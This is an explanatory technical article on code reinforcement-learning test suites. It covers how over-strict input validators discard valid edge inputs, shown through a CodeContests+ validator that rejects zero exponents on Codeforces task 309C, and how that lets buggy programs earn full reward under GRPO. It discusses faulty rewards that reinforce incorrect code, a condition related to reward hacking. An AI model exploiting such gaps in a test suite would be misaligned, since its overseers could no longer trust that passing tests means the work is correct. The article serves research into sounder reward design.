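# Input validators that reject valid edge cases in code reward tests

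## How test inputs are filtered and how a lost input changes the reward

Reinforcement learning on code trains a language model to write programs. For each task, the model writes several programs, a computer runs them on a set of tests, and the programs that pass earn a reward. Training then adjusts the model to write programs like those more often. Many of the tasks come from contest platforms such as Codeforces, which publish their task statements but mostly keep their tests private, so the builders of training sets use machines to generate tests. Some of the generated inputs break the rules of the task, and a program called an input validator discards them. A validator that is too strict can also discard inputs that the task permits, often those at the limits of the rules, such as a list with one element, the value zero, or the largest permitted size. A program with a bug only at those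 limits can then pass every remaining test and earn the full reward.

### From a statement to a reward

In an invented example task, the input is a whole number n between 1 and 200,000, followed on the next line by n whole numbers between 0 and 1,000,000,000. The program must sort the numbers and print the largest gap between neighbours, or 0 if n is 1.

A *generator* is a program that produces candidate inputs for this task, such as random lists, very long lists or lists of equal numbers. The *input validator* accepts or rejects each candidate according to the constraints in the statement. Language models now commonly write both. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026), for instance, prompts a model to write a Python program that prints YES if an input meets all the requirements and NO otherwise. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) has the model write a function that checks value types,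 ranges, numerical relations and logical constraints. Some tasks require a single function instead of a whole program, and for these a list of *preconditions* written as assertions is in effect a validator. A precondition is a condition that a function's arguments must meet for its behaviour to be defined.

Next, a *reference solution*, a program that the builders trust to be correct, runs on every accepted input to produce the expected output. A *checker* then decides whether a submitted program's output is correct. For the gap task it only needs to compare two numbers, but for a task with many right answers it has to determine whether the output is one of them. (The YES-or-NO program above is called an "input checker" in its prompt, but it is a validator because it tests inputs rather than outputs.) The accepted inputs, with their expected outputs or a checker, make up the *test suite*.

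The reward is 1 if the program's output matches on every test and 0 otherwise, a rule that *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) states formally. Contests work the same way, as *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) explains, and count a submission as correct only if it passes all tests within the time and memory limits. A single test can therefore decide the reward. If a program crashes on lists with n = 1, one such list in the suite is enough to deny it the reward, but if the suite has none, no number of other tests will expose the crash.

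Validators are needed despite this danger because unfiltered tests can contain invalid inputs. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) ran its new validators over the 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests, an older and widely used dataset, and only 67.1% passed. The tests that failed include any valid inputs that the validators wrongly rejected. The pipeline in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) keeps a set of generated tests only if at least two verified human solutions agree on all the outputs, but some of the inputs it keeps still violate hidden constraints.

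Invalid inputs can make correct programs fail. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a task about trees, which are networks without loops. The program receives the sum of the distances from each point to all the others and must recover the length of every edge. The task statement guarantees that the lengths are positive whole numbers. One generated test was a chain of eight points whose first two sums were 32 and 28. These sums must differ by six times the length of the first edge, so that length would have to be two thirds. The validator had checked the shape of the tree and the range of the sums, but not whether whole-number lengths could produce those sums. The reference solution printed 0 for that edge, and correct programs from the model in training failed the test. In the same paper,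 the open-weight model Qwen3-32B was trained with all-or-nothing rewards and scored 67.84 on LiveCodeBench, a standard set of programming tasks, when a validator had filtered the training tests, and 66.02 when no validator had.

### Two errors that pull in opposite directions

Let V be the set of *valid inputs*, which the statement permits, and let A be the set of inputs that the validator accepts. A perfect validator has A = V. A validator is *over-strict* if it rejects some valid inputs and *over-lenient* if it accepts some invalid ones. A validator can be both, for example if it rejects a valid n = 1 and omits the check on the upper limit of the values. An *edge input* is a valid input at a limit of what the statement permits, such as a smallest or largest value, an empty or one-element structure, or a maximal size.

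The literature uses "false positive" and "false negative" in two ways. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) applies them to inputs, calling a wrongly rejected input a "False Negative" of the validator and a wrongly accepted one a "False Positive". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, applies them to a model's responses, so that a false positive rewards an incorrect response and a false negative rejects a correct one. A validator's false negative removes a test from the suite, which can never make a program fail but can let an incorrect one pass, producing a false positive in the second sense. It is safest to keep *false positive* for an incorrect program that passes the suite and *false negative* for a correct program that fails it, and to call the validator's own errors wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted inputs.

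Zhou and colleagues describe the validator as the component that keeps false negatives down, because it stops correct programs from failing on malformed data, and the generator as the component that keeps false positives down. This is right about inputs the validator wrongly accepts. But if the validator rejects the generator's most subtle edge cases, false positives go up.

An overly strict validator is also harder to notice than an overly lenient one. A suite's *true positive rate* is the share of correct programs that it passes, and its *true negative rate* is the share of incorrect programs that it fails. Wrongly accepted inputs tend to lower the true positive rate, and someone who sees a trusted program fail looks for the cause. Wrongly rejected inputs lower the true negative rate, but so does a generator that never produced the edge inputs, and nobody can tell from the finished suite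 which of the two happened.

Audits often check the accepted tests but not the rejected ones. Zhang and colleagues examined their filter on about 3,300 tasks with some 200 raw tests each. The validators rejected around 30% of the tests, and manual inspection found that about 10% of the accepted tests were still invalid. They report no such inspection of the rejected tests, which must have numbered close to 200,000, so the number of valid inputs among them is unknown.

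### The chance that a buggy program passes

How much a rejected input matters depends on how many others like it remain. Suppose the generator draws candidate inputs from a probability distribution D, and write D(S) for the chance that a candidate falls in a set S. Let F be the set of valid inputs on which some incorrect program fails. The validator removes every candidate outside A, so the chance that a test in the suite exposes the program is D(F and A) / D(A), where "F and A" means the inputs that lie in both sets. If the suite has m tests, drawn independently, the program passes all of them with probability

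(1 − D(F and A) / D(A))^m.

Consider a program for the gap task that removes repeated numbers before looking for the largest gap. If only one distinct number is left, there are no gaps to compare and the program crashes, so F is the set of lists with a single distinct value. We assume that every candidate is valid and that 5% of candidates belong to F, with 4% being lists with n = 1 and 1% being longer lists of equal numbers. We set m to 25, the average number of tests per task in the smallest release of CodeContests+.

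With a correct validator, each test exposes the bug with probability 0.05, so the program passes with probability 0.95^25, or about 0.28. If the validator requires n ≥ 2, it rejects four fifths of F. The rest of F makes up 1% of all candidates, and the validator accepts 96% of all candidates, so each test exposes the bug with probability 0.01/0.96 and the program passes with probability of about 0.77. If the validator requires two different values in the list, it rejects all of F and the program always passes.

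Adding tests helps only in the first two cases. With 98 tests, the average in the largest release of the same dataset, the program's chance of passing falls to below 0.01 with the correct validator and to 0.36 with the one that requires n ≥ 2. The second suite would need about 122 tests, instead of 25, to bring the chance down to 0.28. Where the validator rejects all of F, the chance is 1 for every m, and more computing power doesn't help because each new test goes through the same filter.

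The formula assumes independent draws, but real generators do not draw inputs independently, and a well-written one includes a command that deliberately produces the case n = 1. With a correct validator, the buggy program then always fails instead of passing 28% of the time, but it still passes if the validator rejects all of F. So the formula, if anything, understates how much an over-strict validator can change the reward.

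### What the lost input does to one training step

A reward matters through its effect on the model, and in many current procedures that effect depends on the other programs in the same batch. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has the model write a group of programs for one task and gives each an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

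A program with a positive advantage becomes more likely in future, one with a negative advantage less likely, and the size of the number sets the strength of the push. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

In a group of eight programs, the number that Shi and colleagues sample per task, three might be correct, two wrong only on edge inputs, and three plainly wrong. If the suite contains the edge inputs, three programs earn 1 and five earn 0. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.484, so each correct program has an advantage of 0.625/0.484, or 1.29, and every other program has −0.77. If an over-strict validator has removed the edge inputs, five programs earn 1. The mean rises to 0.625 and the standard deviation is unchanged.

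| Programs | Number | Reward and advantage with edge inputs | Reward and advantage without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 | 1, +1.29 | 1, +0.77 |
| Wrong only on edge inputs | 2 | 0, −0.77 | 1, +0.77 |
| Plainly wrong | 3 | 0, −0.77 | 0, −1.29 |

Training goes from discouraging the two edge-buggy programs to encouraging them exactly as strongly as the correct ones. The correct programs lose two fifths of their encouragement, which goes to the buggy ones. These effects do not depend on the details of the rule. Wang and colleagues use rewards of +1 and −1, and the advantages come out the same because the formula cancels any change of scale. A variant called Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, and with it the advantage of each edge-buggy program changes from −0.375 to +0.375.

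The effect of losing the edge inputs depends on the mix of programs in the group. If six programs are correct and two fail only on edge cases, a sound test suite gives each of those two an advantage of −1.73. Without the edge inputs, all eight programs earn 1, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. If two programs fail only on edge cases and the other six fail on ordinary inputs, a sound suite fails all eight and gives no signal, but a suite without the edge inputs gives each of the two an advantage of +1.73.

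The error from a missing edge input also repeats, because the test suite for a task stays fixed. By contrast, some studies of faulty rewards add random errors that are redrawn at each attempt and partly average out over training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) points out that with weak suites in general, the same wrong program passes the same tests every time it appears. Gupta and Joshi add that GRPO amplifies whatever the tests accept, including false positives.

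Partial credit does not help when a validator rejects a valid edge case. Zhang and colleagues give a program up to a tenth of a point for passing some of the tests, which reduces the loss when an invalid test fails a correct program. But a program that mishandles the rejected edge case and passes all the remaining tests still receives the full reward.

It is less clear whether all this makes the trained model measurably worse. Zhang trained small models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) for 400 steps on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, rewarding some runs by the original three or so tests per task and others by about a hundred additional ones. In the main model family, the weak tests rewarded 2,821 programs that the additional tests would have failed, and inspection showed that about 48% of these were wrong. Yet on tasks held out from training, the runs with weak tests ended only 0.20 percentage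 points behind. Their suites were weak because they had few tests, not because a whole class of inputs had been filtered out. The experiment confirms that buggy programs are rewarded, but it does not show what longer training of larger models on over-strict suites would do. A held-out suite can also reveal the harm only if its own inputs include the edge cases.

### How a validator becomes too strict

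A model writes a validator from a prose problem statement, and *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency* (2025) notes that there is no ground truth to check the validator against. The simplest mistake is an off-by-one bound, as in Shi and colleagues' example of a validator that tests N < 100 where the statement has N ≤ 100. In the gap task, the same mistake would remove the lists with n = 200,000, and no other inputs expose a program whose array is one element too short.

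A validator may also enforce an assumption that the problem statement never makes. Example lists usually have distinct values and example graphs are usually connected, so a model may mistake these properties for rules. The prompt can also encourage this mistake. Zhang and colleagues use the same prompt for every task, and it includes "no duplicate points" among its examples of constraints to check. If a model applies that example to a task where points may coincide, its validator will reject every input with duplicate points, and the tests can't catch programs that mishandle them.

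Formatting is a less obvious cause. The same prompt requires strict reading with testlib, a library for contest setters whose functions check for exactly one space or one line break at a given place, so a stray space at the end of a line causes a rejection. Such rejections would mostly just waste tests if they were spread evenly over all inputs, but they can be concentrated on one kind of input. For an empty list, one generator may print a blank line and another may print nothing. If the generator and validator follow different conventions, the validator rejects every empty list and accepts all other lists.

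Other validators have correct logic but fail on large inputs. Checking that all values are distinct by comparing each pair takes about 20 billion comparisons for a list of 200,000 numbers and will run out of time. A recursive check that a graph is connected can exhaust its memory on a long chain, and a 32-bit sum of large values can overflow and come out negative. A pipeline that keeps only the inputs its validator accepts treats a crash or a timeout as a rejection, so it loses the largest inputs, which would have exposed slow programs.

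Finally, the model may copy a range from the problem statement incorrectly. In CodeContests+, the validator for Codeforces task 309C required some numbers to be at least 1, although the statement allows them to be 0.

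## A validator that excluded the value zero

Task 309C, "Memory for Arrays", concerns a computer memory in which some cells already hold data. The free cells form unbroken runs called clusters. The input gives the number of cells a_i in each of n clusters and an exponent b_j for each of m arrays, which needs 2^(b_j) consecutive cells. Each array must fit inside one cluster, and arrays cannot share cells. The program must print the largest number of arrays that can fit.

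Beijing Jiaotong University hosts a copy of the statement on its own judging site. In BJTU's *Memory for Arrays*, n and m lie between 1 and 1,000,000, each a_i lies between 1 and 1,000,000,000, and the limit on the arrays is

1 ≤ 2^(b_j) ≤ 1,000,000,000.

This limit applies to the size of an array, not to its exponent b_j. The exponent can be any whole number from 0 to 29, since 2^29 is 536,870,912 and 2^30 is just over a billion. An array with b_j = 0 occupies a single cell because 2^0 is 1.

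A language model wrote the CodeContests+ validator from the problem statement. In the code that Shi and colleagues print, the validator first requires each b_j to be between 1 and 60, then computes 2^(b_j) and rejects the input if the result exceeds a billion. Together, these checks accept only exponents from 1 to 29. The limits on n, m and the a_i are correct, so the validator accepts no invalid values and wrongly rejects only zeros among the exponents. The lower limit of 1 may come from the inequality above, where it applies to the array's size rather than its exponent, but this is a guess.

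(The prose in the same appendix is less reliable than the code. It gives the task the name "Memory Management" and describes the repair as a change from the range 0 to 60 to the range 0 to 29, whereas the code changes from 1 to 60 to 0 to 29.)

The validator rejects the whole input if the list contains even one zero. If a generator draws each exponent uniformly at random from 0 to 29, an input with m arrays contains no zero with probability (29/30)^m. That is 71% for 10 arrays, about 3% for 100 and almost 0% for 1,000. So the validator would reject almost every large test from a generator that followed the statement.

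### A bug that only zeros expose

The usual solution is greedy, and a Chinese blog post on 309C, *CodeForces*, also combines a greedy method with bit operations. The program first splits every cluster into pieces whose sizes are different powers of two, so that a cluster of 13 cells becomes pieces of 8, 4 and 1. This split doesn't reduce the number of arrays that fit, because if we lay out the arrays in a cluster from largest to smallest, and the pieces in the same order, no array crosses the border between two pieces.

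The program then takes the arrays from smallest to largest and puts each into the smallest free piece that can hold it. If the piece is too big, the program cuts off what the array needs and keeps the remainder as smaller pieces. It stops when an array has nowhere to go, because the remaining arrays are at least as large. In Python, the method looks like this:

```
def answer(a, b):
    free = [0] * 30              # free[k] = number of free pieces of size 2^k
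    for cells in a:
        for k in range(0, 30):   # split the cluster into powers of two
            if (cells >> k) & 1:
                free[k] += 1
    placed = 0
    for e in sorted(b):          # smallest arrays first
        k = e
        while k < 30 and free[k] == 0:
            k += 1
        if k == 30:
            break                # no piece is large enough
        free[k] -= 1
        for j in range(e, k):    # keep the remainder
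            free[j] += 1
        placed += 1
    return placed
```

As an illustration, we can make the program faulty by changing `range(0, 30)` to `range(1, 30)`, so that the splitting starts from pieces of size 2. This version is not a submission from any dataset. It omits the single cell left over in every cluster with an odd number of cells, so it splits a cluster of 13 into 8 and 4 and ignores a cluster of 1.

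This single-cell bug has no effect as long as every b_j is at least 1. The cells of a cluster are all free and lie in a row, so a set of arrays fits in a cluster of a cells exactly when its total size is at most a. Every array's size is a power of two and at least 2, so the total is even. If a is odd, an even total that is at most a is also at most a − 1, so the cluster can hold the same sets of arrays with or without its last cell. This is true of every cluster, so the largest number of arrays that fit is also the same, and the faulty program prints the correct answer.

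The argument fails when b can be 0, because an array of size 1 can make the total odd. The smallest counterexample has one cluster of size 1 and one array with b = 0. The array fits, so the answer is 1, but the program discards the only free cell and prints 0.

Among valid inputs, the program therefore fails only on those that contain a zero. The validator rejects all of these, so the program passes no matter how many tests the suite has. The program also runs no slower than the correct version, so a time limit does not catch it.

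The accepted tests still examine most of the method. When every exponent is at least 1, we can halve the size of every array, and halve every cluster and round down, without changing the answer. So the tests can check whether a program sorts the arrays, splits the pieces and stops correctly at every size from 2 upwards. A program with a general error in its splitting would probably fail some of them. The excluded tests are needed only to catch programs that wrongly treat the smallest size differently from the others. This is a narrow class of bugs, but programmers often make mistakes where a loop starts or ends.

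### The sample input that contains zeros

The copy of the task statement on BJTU's site includes two sample inputs with their answers. The first has clusters of 8, 4, 3, 2 and 2 cells and arrays with exponents 3, 2 and 2, and its answer is 2. The second has ten clusters of one cell each and six arrays with exponent 0, and its answer is 6.

The printed validator accepts the first sample but rejects the second as soon as it reads the first exponent. This is hard to reconcile with the procedure in CodeContests+, where Wang and colleagues report that they ran each validator on the sample inputs from the problem statement and sent any failure back to the model for revision. By that account, the second sample should have exposed the fault before the validator filtered any generated tests.

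One possible explanation is that the data the pipeline sampled contained only the first one. Another is that the check found the failure, but the revisions ended before the model fixed it. The validator that Shi and colleagues printed may also differ from the one that was checked. Wang and colleagues claim only that their supervision could detect most of the model's errors, and Shi and colleagues do not mention the samples when they discuss this fault. Examining the samples stored with the task would test the first explanation but could not distinguish between the other two.

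The second sample may also make the validator's fault matter less in practice. A model in training that sees the whole statement can work through the sample before it submits a program. If its program has the single-cell bug, it will get 0 instead of 6 and have a chance to correct the mistake, even if no test in the suite would have caught it.

A second constructed program passes both samples despite a different bug. It splits the clusters correctly but mishandles the remainder of a piece. Its last inner loop uses `range(max(e, 1), k)` instead of `range(e, k)`, so it never saves a remainder of size 1. If it puts a one-cell array into a piece of size 2, it loses the other cell. When every exponent is at least 1, all remainders have a size of 2 or more, and the program takes the same steps as the correct one. It passes the second sample because every array there finds a piece of its own size,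 so nothing is cut. But with one cluster of size 2 and two arrays of size 1, it prints 1 instead of 2.

| Clusters | Exponents | Correct answer | With the single-cell bug | With the remainder bug | Original validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 4, 3, 2, 2 (first sample) | 3, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | accepts |
| ten clusters of 1 (second sample) | six zeros | 6 | 0 | 6 | rejects |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | rejects |
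| 2 | 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | rejects |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | rejects |

The input in the last row exposes both bugs, and anyone can check it by hand. Adding the official samples to the test suite would not fully make up for the validator, because a program with the remainder bug can handle the one use of zero in the second sample and still fail on others.

### Why the repair needs new tests

Shi and colleagues found the fault by having a model search for valid inputs that the validator would reject. Their repaired validator reads each exponent as a whole number from 0 to 29. It no longer needs to compute 2^(b_j), because every exponent in that range gives an array size between 1 and a billion. It accepts exactly the values the statement permits.

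Repairing the validator does not change any reward by itself. CodeContests+ includes ready-made tests, and Wang and colleagues state that all of them passed the validators. If the printed validator filtered them, none of the tests for 309C contains a zero. The repaired validator would accept all of those tests again, and both faulty programs would still pass. The rejected inputs are no longer in the suite, so someone has to generate them again.

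Rerunning the old generator after repairing the validator might not restore the missing tests. In the CodeContests+ pipeline, a rejected test goes back to the model that wrote the generator, together with the reason for the rejection, and the model revises the generator until all its tests pass. If the original generator for 309C drew exponents from 0 to 29, the validator's rejections would have led the model to change the range to 1 to 29. The revised generator would then never produce a zero, whatever random seed it was given. A developer who repairs a validator should therefore also check that the generator can still produce the inputs that the old version rejected.

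Even a test with zeros may fail to expose the bugs. With one cluster of 1,001 cells and 500 arrays of size 1, the correct answer is 500, and both faulty programs also print 500 because the cluster has spare cells. With 1,001 arrays, which fill the cluster exactly, the correct answer is 1,001, but the program with the single-cell bug prints 1,000 and the one with the remainder bug prints 501. Large random tests often resemble the first case because clusters with millions of cells have plenty of room for the smallest arrays. The new tests should include small or crowded clusters in which every cell affects the answer.

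Nobody has measured how much this fault affected training. Shi and colleagues write that it could mask bugs in programs that fail on blocks of size 1, but they do not count any programs that benefited. They also report about 6,000 task-submission pairs where the verdict of the CodeContests+ tests differed from the submission's known label. That total covers the whole dataset and disagreements from any cause, so it cannot be used to estimate the effect of one validator.

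Counting such mistakes for 309C would be fairly simple. CodeContests contains human submissions labeled correct or incorrect, so a researcher could take the incorrect ones that pass all the existing tests and run them on new inputs with zeros. This would show whether people make these mistakes on this task. To find out how often a model was rewarded for them, the researcher would need to obtain the programs the model wrote during training and run them on the same inputs.

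## CodeContests+: validators checked on sample inputs

The faulty validator for 309C came from a pipeline that wrote validators for thousands of tasks. Wang and colleagues, at Peking University and ByteDance, started from the 13,610 tasks in CodeContests. They removed tasks that were unsuitable for training, such as those that had no statement, had no correct submission or relied on a picture. They then replaced every test for the remaining 11,690 tasks. To do this, they used two agents, which are language models that write a program, receive the results of running it and then revise it.

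The first agent reads the task statement, summarises the constraints and lists mistakes contestants might make. It then writes a generator in C++ and about 20 commands. Each command runs the generator with particular settings, such as size and pattern type, and produces one test input. The second agent reads the same statement, lists the limits on values, format and structure, and writes the validator. If the validator rejects an input, it prints the constraint that the input broke and, where possible, the line where this happened. The first agent uses that message to revise its generator and commands, and this repeats until every input passes.

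### What a rejection does to the generator

Wang and colleagues print the generator and all 20 commands for Codeforces task 152E, which is set in a rectangular garden divided into squares with flowers on each. The program must join up to seven marked squares with concrete and destroy as few flowers as possible. The garden can have at most 200 squares, with at most 100 along each side. The first command generates a garden of one square, and two others give every square the smallest or the largest number of flowers. Only one command generates a garden with 100 rows.

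If the validator for this task allowed at most 99 rows, nineteen commands would pass, and the first agent would receive a message that n must lie between 1 and 99. The obvious repair is to change 100 to 99 in the remaining command. Every input would then pass, and the cycle would end. But a program that numbers the rows from 1 and uses an array with indices 0 to 99 goes outside the array only when n = 100, so no test would catch the bug.

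As with the zeros in 309C, the rejection changes what the generator produces, whereas a plain filter would only have dropped that input. Repairing the validator later would therefore not bring the input back. Extra seeds would not either, because they change the flowers and some of the marked squares but not n or m. The five releases of CodeContests+ run each command between one and five times with different random seeds, so the largest release would have five gardens with 99 rows and none with 100.

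The printed list of commands also has a gap that no validator caused. The problem statement allows 100 columns, but the widest garden in the list has 50. In the finished suite, this gap would look exactly like the one caused by the faulty validator.

When the generator and validator disagree about an input, the pipeline changes only the generator. The agent that wrote the generator has no chance to argue that the input was valid. If both agents misread the problem statement in the same way, the generator never produces the valid input that the validator would reject, so no disagreement occurs.

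### What the sample inputs can catch

The pipeline's one safeguard against over-strict validators is to run each of them on the sample inputs in the task statement, which are valid by definition. If a validator rejects a sample, the second agent receives the sample and the validator's output and revises the validator. The agent also receives reports of compilation failures, crashes and timeouts.

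Wang and colleagues designed this check around two classes of error. In the first, the agent understands the constraints but makes a coding mistake, so the validator fails to run or rejects valid inputs. In the second, the agent overlooks a constraint, so the validator accepts invalid inputs. They report having no automatic method for the second class.

The validator that Wang and colleagues print as a demonstration in their preprint accepts some invalid inputs. It is for a map-colouring task whose statement, also reproduced in the preprint, allows at most 35 maps per input, but the validator doesn't check this limit. It also accepts two countries with identical borders, although countries may not overlap, because it checks only for borders that cross and for corners strictly inside another country. Sample inputs can't expose either fault because they are all valid, and both faults affect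 only invalid inputs.

The two classes don't cover an agent that misreads or invents a constraint. Its validator would enforce a rule that isn't in the problem statement and would reject valid inputs. The sample check uses only the validator's verdict, so it can catch this error too, but only if a sample input breaks the invented rule.

The chance that sample inputs expose a faulty validator depends on how many inputs the fault affects. If samples were typical inputs and a validator wrongly rejected a share p of those, s samples would expose the fault with probability 1 − (1 − p)^s. With two samples, this is 75% for a fault that affects half of all inputs and about 2% for one that affects 1 in 100. The check is therefore likely to catch a validator that reads lines in the wrong order or expects the wrong format, but likely to miss a single wrong limit.

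Samples are also not typical inputs. Their purpose is to explain the task, so a reader must be able to follow them by hand, and a list of 200,000 numbers would not fit on the page. Maximal sizes are therefore almost always missing. The smallest cases are short enough to print, but they often explain little, and an author with room for two or three samples has better uses for the space. In 309C, the cluster count, array count, cluster size and exponent have eight limits between them. The two samples reach only two, the smallest cluster and the smallest exponent. (The second of these is the zero that the printed validator rejects, so here the samples were better than usual.)

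Wang and colleagues do not report how many validators failed the check, how many of those the agent repaired, or how many over-strict validators remained. The only remaining error they mention is invalid data.

### The rejected third of CodeContests

The new validators accepted 67.1% of the old tests in CodeContests (0.79 million of 1.18 million), so Wang and colleagues conclude that about a third of the old tests are incorrect.

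The 67.1% figure is the share of old tests that the new validators accepted. If the validators were perfect, it would also be the share of valid tests. They are not, so the roughly 390,000 rejected tests may include valid ones, the accepted tests may include invalid ones, and the true share could be higher or lower than 67.1%. The same table gives CodeContests+ a pass rate of 100%, but the pipeline kept revising each generator until its inputs passed, so even a badly over-strict validator would have produced that figure.

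Many of the rejected tests are probably invalid. CodeContests obtained them by mutation, which alters or recombines existing inputs without regard to the problem statement. If a task requires a network without loops, a random change can easily add a loop. But mutation also produces valid inputs that a person would be unlikely to write, and an over-strict validator would reject those too.

An audit could estimate how many of the rejected tests are valid by drawing a random sample and comparing each test with its problem statement. If none of 300 sampled tests were valid, the share of valid inputs among all rejected tests would very likely be below 1%, or fewer than 4,000 tests. If 30 were valid, the estimate would be about 39,000, give or take 13,000. The sample should cover many tasks, because one wrong limit can reject dozens of tests for the same task. The audit would be fairly quick, since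 the validator reports which constraint each input broke and the auditor can start by checking whether the statement contains it.

Such an audit would find only faults that the old tests trigger. If mutation never produced a list of maximum length for some task, the rejected tests can't show whether the new validator would have accepted one. The audit would still replace an assumption about the rejected third with a measurement.

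### How the suites judge human programs

Wang and colleagues did test the finished suites thoroughly, using up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect labelled human submissions per task from CodeContests. They ran these 1.72 million submissions, which covered 10,166 tasks, on both datasets, and this took more than 300 million program executions. They then calculated the true positive and true negative rates for each task.

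They then counted the tasks on which both rates exceeded a threshold, using thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9. The largest release of CodeContests+ had almost twice as many such tasks as CodeContests. Even the smallest release, with a quarter as many tests as CodeContests, had over 80% more of these tasks.

Much of the difference comes from old test suites that rejected nearly every program, correct or not. On more than 4,000 tasks, they passed at most a tenth of the correct programs and failed at least nine tenths of the incorrect ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this to invalid inputs and to the lack of checkers for tasks with several right answers, which are about a quarter of the tasks on Codeforces. CodeContests+ fixed both problems at once, so the study doesn't show how much the validators contributed.

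Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeContests-O*, a later dataset built on this one, ran a similar comparison with about 11 million human programs.

| Dataset | Average tests per task | True positive rate | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 96 | 85.18% | 81.52% |
| CodeContests+, smallest release | 25 | 85.68% | 86.03% |
| CodeContests+, middle release | 62 | 85.05% | 88.82% |
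| CodeContests+, largest release | 97 | 83.84% | 89.35% |
| CodeContests-O | 40 | 89.37% | 90.89% |

The first row is hard to reconcile with the earlier study. If 4,000 of 10,166 tasks have a true positive rate of at most 0.1, the average over all of them can't exceed about 65%, yet Cai and colleagues report 85%. They had discarded human programs that failed the public tests, and they found that checkers raised the true positive rate on every dataset, so differences in judging may explain part of the gap. In that case, the low rates in the first study are weaker evidence that a third of the old inputs are invalid. (The true negative rates are disputed too: Zhou and colleagues found slightly more incorrect programs passing CodeContests+ than CodeContests, 8.6% against 7.7%.)

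Across the three releases of CodeContests+, the first 36 or so tests added by using more seeds raise the true negative rate by 2.8 percentage points, but the next 36 raise it by only 0.5, and more than a tenth of the incorrect programs still pass. We would expect this levelling off if some bugs appear only on inputs that the pipeline never produces. An over-strict validator or a generator with missing commands could explain it equally well. The true positive rate also falls as tests are added, so some of the new tests fail programs labelled correct.

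Those labels can be wrong. For Codeforces task 392D, the pipeline produced an input on which a submission that had passed all the official tests printed 2 instead of 3. The study still counts that submission as correct, so it scores the suite lower for including a valid test that found a real bug.

A suite can also score well even if its validator is too strict. A suite with a true negative rate of 0.9 may pass 10 of 100 incorrect human programs. If three of the 100 fail only on inputs that the validator rejects, and the suite catches all the others, its rate is 0.97. Selecting tasks with high rates would keep this suite, and a model in training could still earn full reward for programs with the same three mistakes.

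### What better suites did for training

For their training experiment, Wang and colleagues kept only the tasks on which both rates were at least 0.9 and called this subset CodeContests+-Verified. They taught the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B to reason using worked examples, then applied GRPO, once with the verified suites and once with the original CodeContests. They tested both resulting models on LiveCodeBench tasks from August 2024 to February 2025 and averaged the results of 15 attempts per task.

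The model trained on the new suites scored 0.637 and the other scored 0.622. Its lead was 0.7 percentage points on easy tasks, 2.6 on medium ones and 1.1 on hard ones. These differences are small, and Wang and colleagues report no repeated training runs to show how much such scores vary by chance.

The experiment compares two whole packages that differ in their generators, validators and checkers, and the new package's builders had selected it for accuracy on human programs. Neither this experiment nor the quality study isolates the effect of validator strictness. To do that, a researcher would train twice on the same tasks with the same checkers, once with the original validators and once with corrected ones, regenerating the tests each time so that the lost edge inputs could return. Shi and colleagues later corrected some of these validators, which would make the comparison possible.

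In *Themis*, Ye, Liu and colleagues looked more closely at how weak test suites affect training. They distinguish undeserved reward for false positives from undeserved reward for what they call slow positives, programs that give right answers but take too long on large inputs. A validator that rejects small edge inputs causes false positives, and one that rejects or times out on inputs of the maximum size causes slow positives.

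They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a smaller coding model, on 10,000 random tasks from KodCode, a dataset of machine-written tasks and tests. Rewards quickly rose towards 1, so most advantages were close to zero and the model barely changed. Its average score on three benchmarks fell slightly, from 57.2 before training to 56.7 after. Removing easy tasks and tasks with few tests raised the average to 57.7, and giving the filtered set new tests from Themis raised it to 58.8. On LiveCodeBench alone, the new tests raised the score from 17.5 to 19.4.

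The last step is the most informative. Easy tasks also push rewards towards 1, but the filter had already removed many of them, so this step suggests that better tests help even when task difficulty stays about the same. Over-strict validators may therefore do more harm as a model improves. A weak model fails many ordinary tests, so its groups still contain a mix of rewards, whereas a strong model may have only edge-case bugs left. The experiment did not test this, because KodCode's suites were weak for other reasons.

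Themis also has validators, and they raise the same question as the 67.1% figure. A model writes both the generator and the validator, and only 52% to 76% of the generated inputs survive the validator and a run of the reference solution. Ye and colleagues take these rates as proof that filtering is necessary, but they don't say how many of the discarded inputs were valid. The pipeline then shrinks each suite to about 20 tests, deliberately keeping the shortest and longest inputs. This is a sensible way to preserve edge inputs, but it can only keep those the validator accepted, so if the validator requires n ≥ 2, the shortest input in the suite will have at least two elements.

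### Using known programs as feedback

Cai and colleagues object that systems like CodeContests+ are "open-loop". The two agents exchange messages only about whether one machine-written program satisfies another. Nobody runs the tests on known correct and incorrect programs until the suite is finished, and the agent that wrote the generator never receives the results.

CodeContests-O adds this step. For each task, GPT-5 improves the generator and its commands, and the pipeline runs the resulting tests on human programs with known labels. The model then receives the incorrect programs that passed and the correct ones that failed, and edits the generator accordingly. This continues until the true positive rate reaches 0.95 and the true negative rate 0.90, or for at most three rounds. Over the three rounds, the average true positive rate rose from 86.04% to 89.37% and the true negative rate from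 89.42% to 90.89%. (In the published version, Cai and colleagues give final rates of 89.35% and 90.30%, which match the second round in the preprint.)

This kind of feedback can recover an edge input that an over-strict validator has removed. If an incorrect program passes because no test contains a zero, the model is given that program and may infer that zeros would expose it. This matters because CodeContests-O starts from the generators of CodeContests+, including any that the first agent had revised to satisfy a faulty validator. But nothing prompts the model to add zeros unless a human submission in the pool fails on zeros alone. The process also stops once 90% of the incorrect programs fail, even if one missing edge input would expose all the rest.

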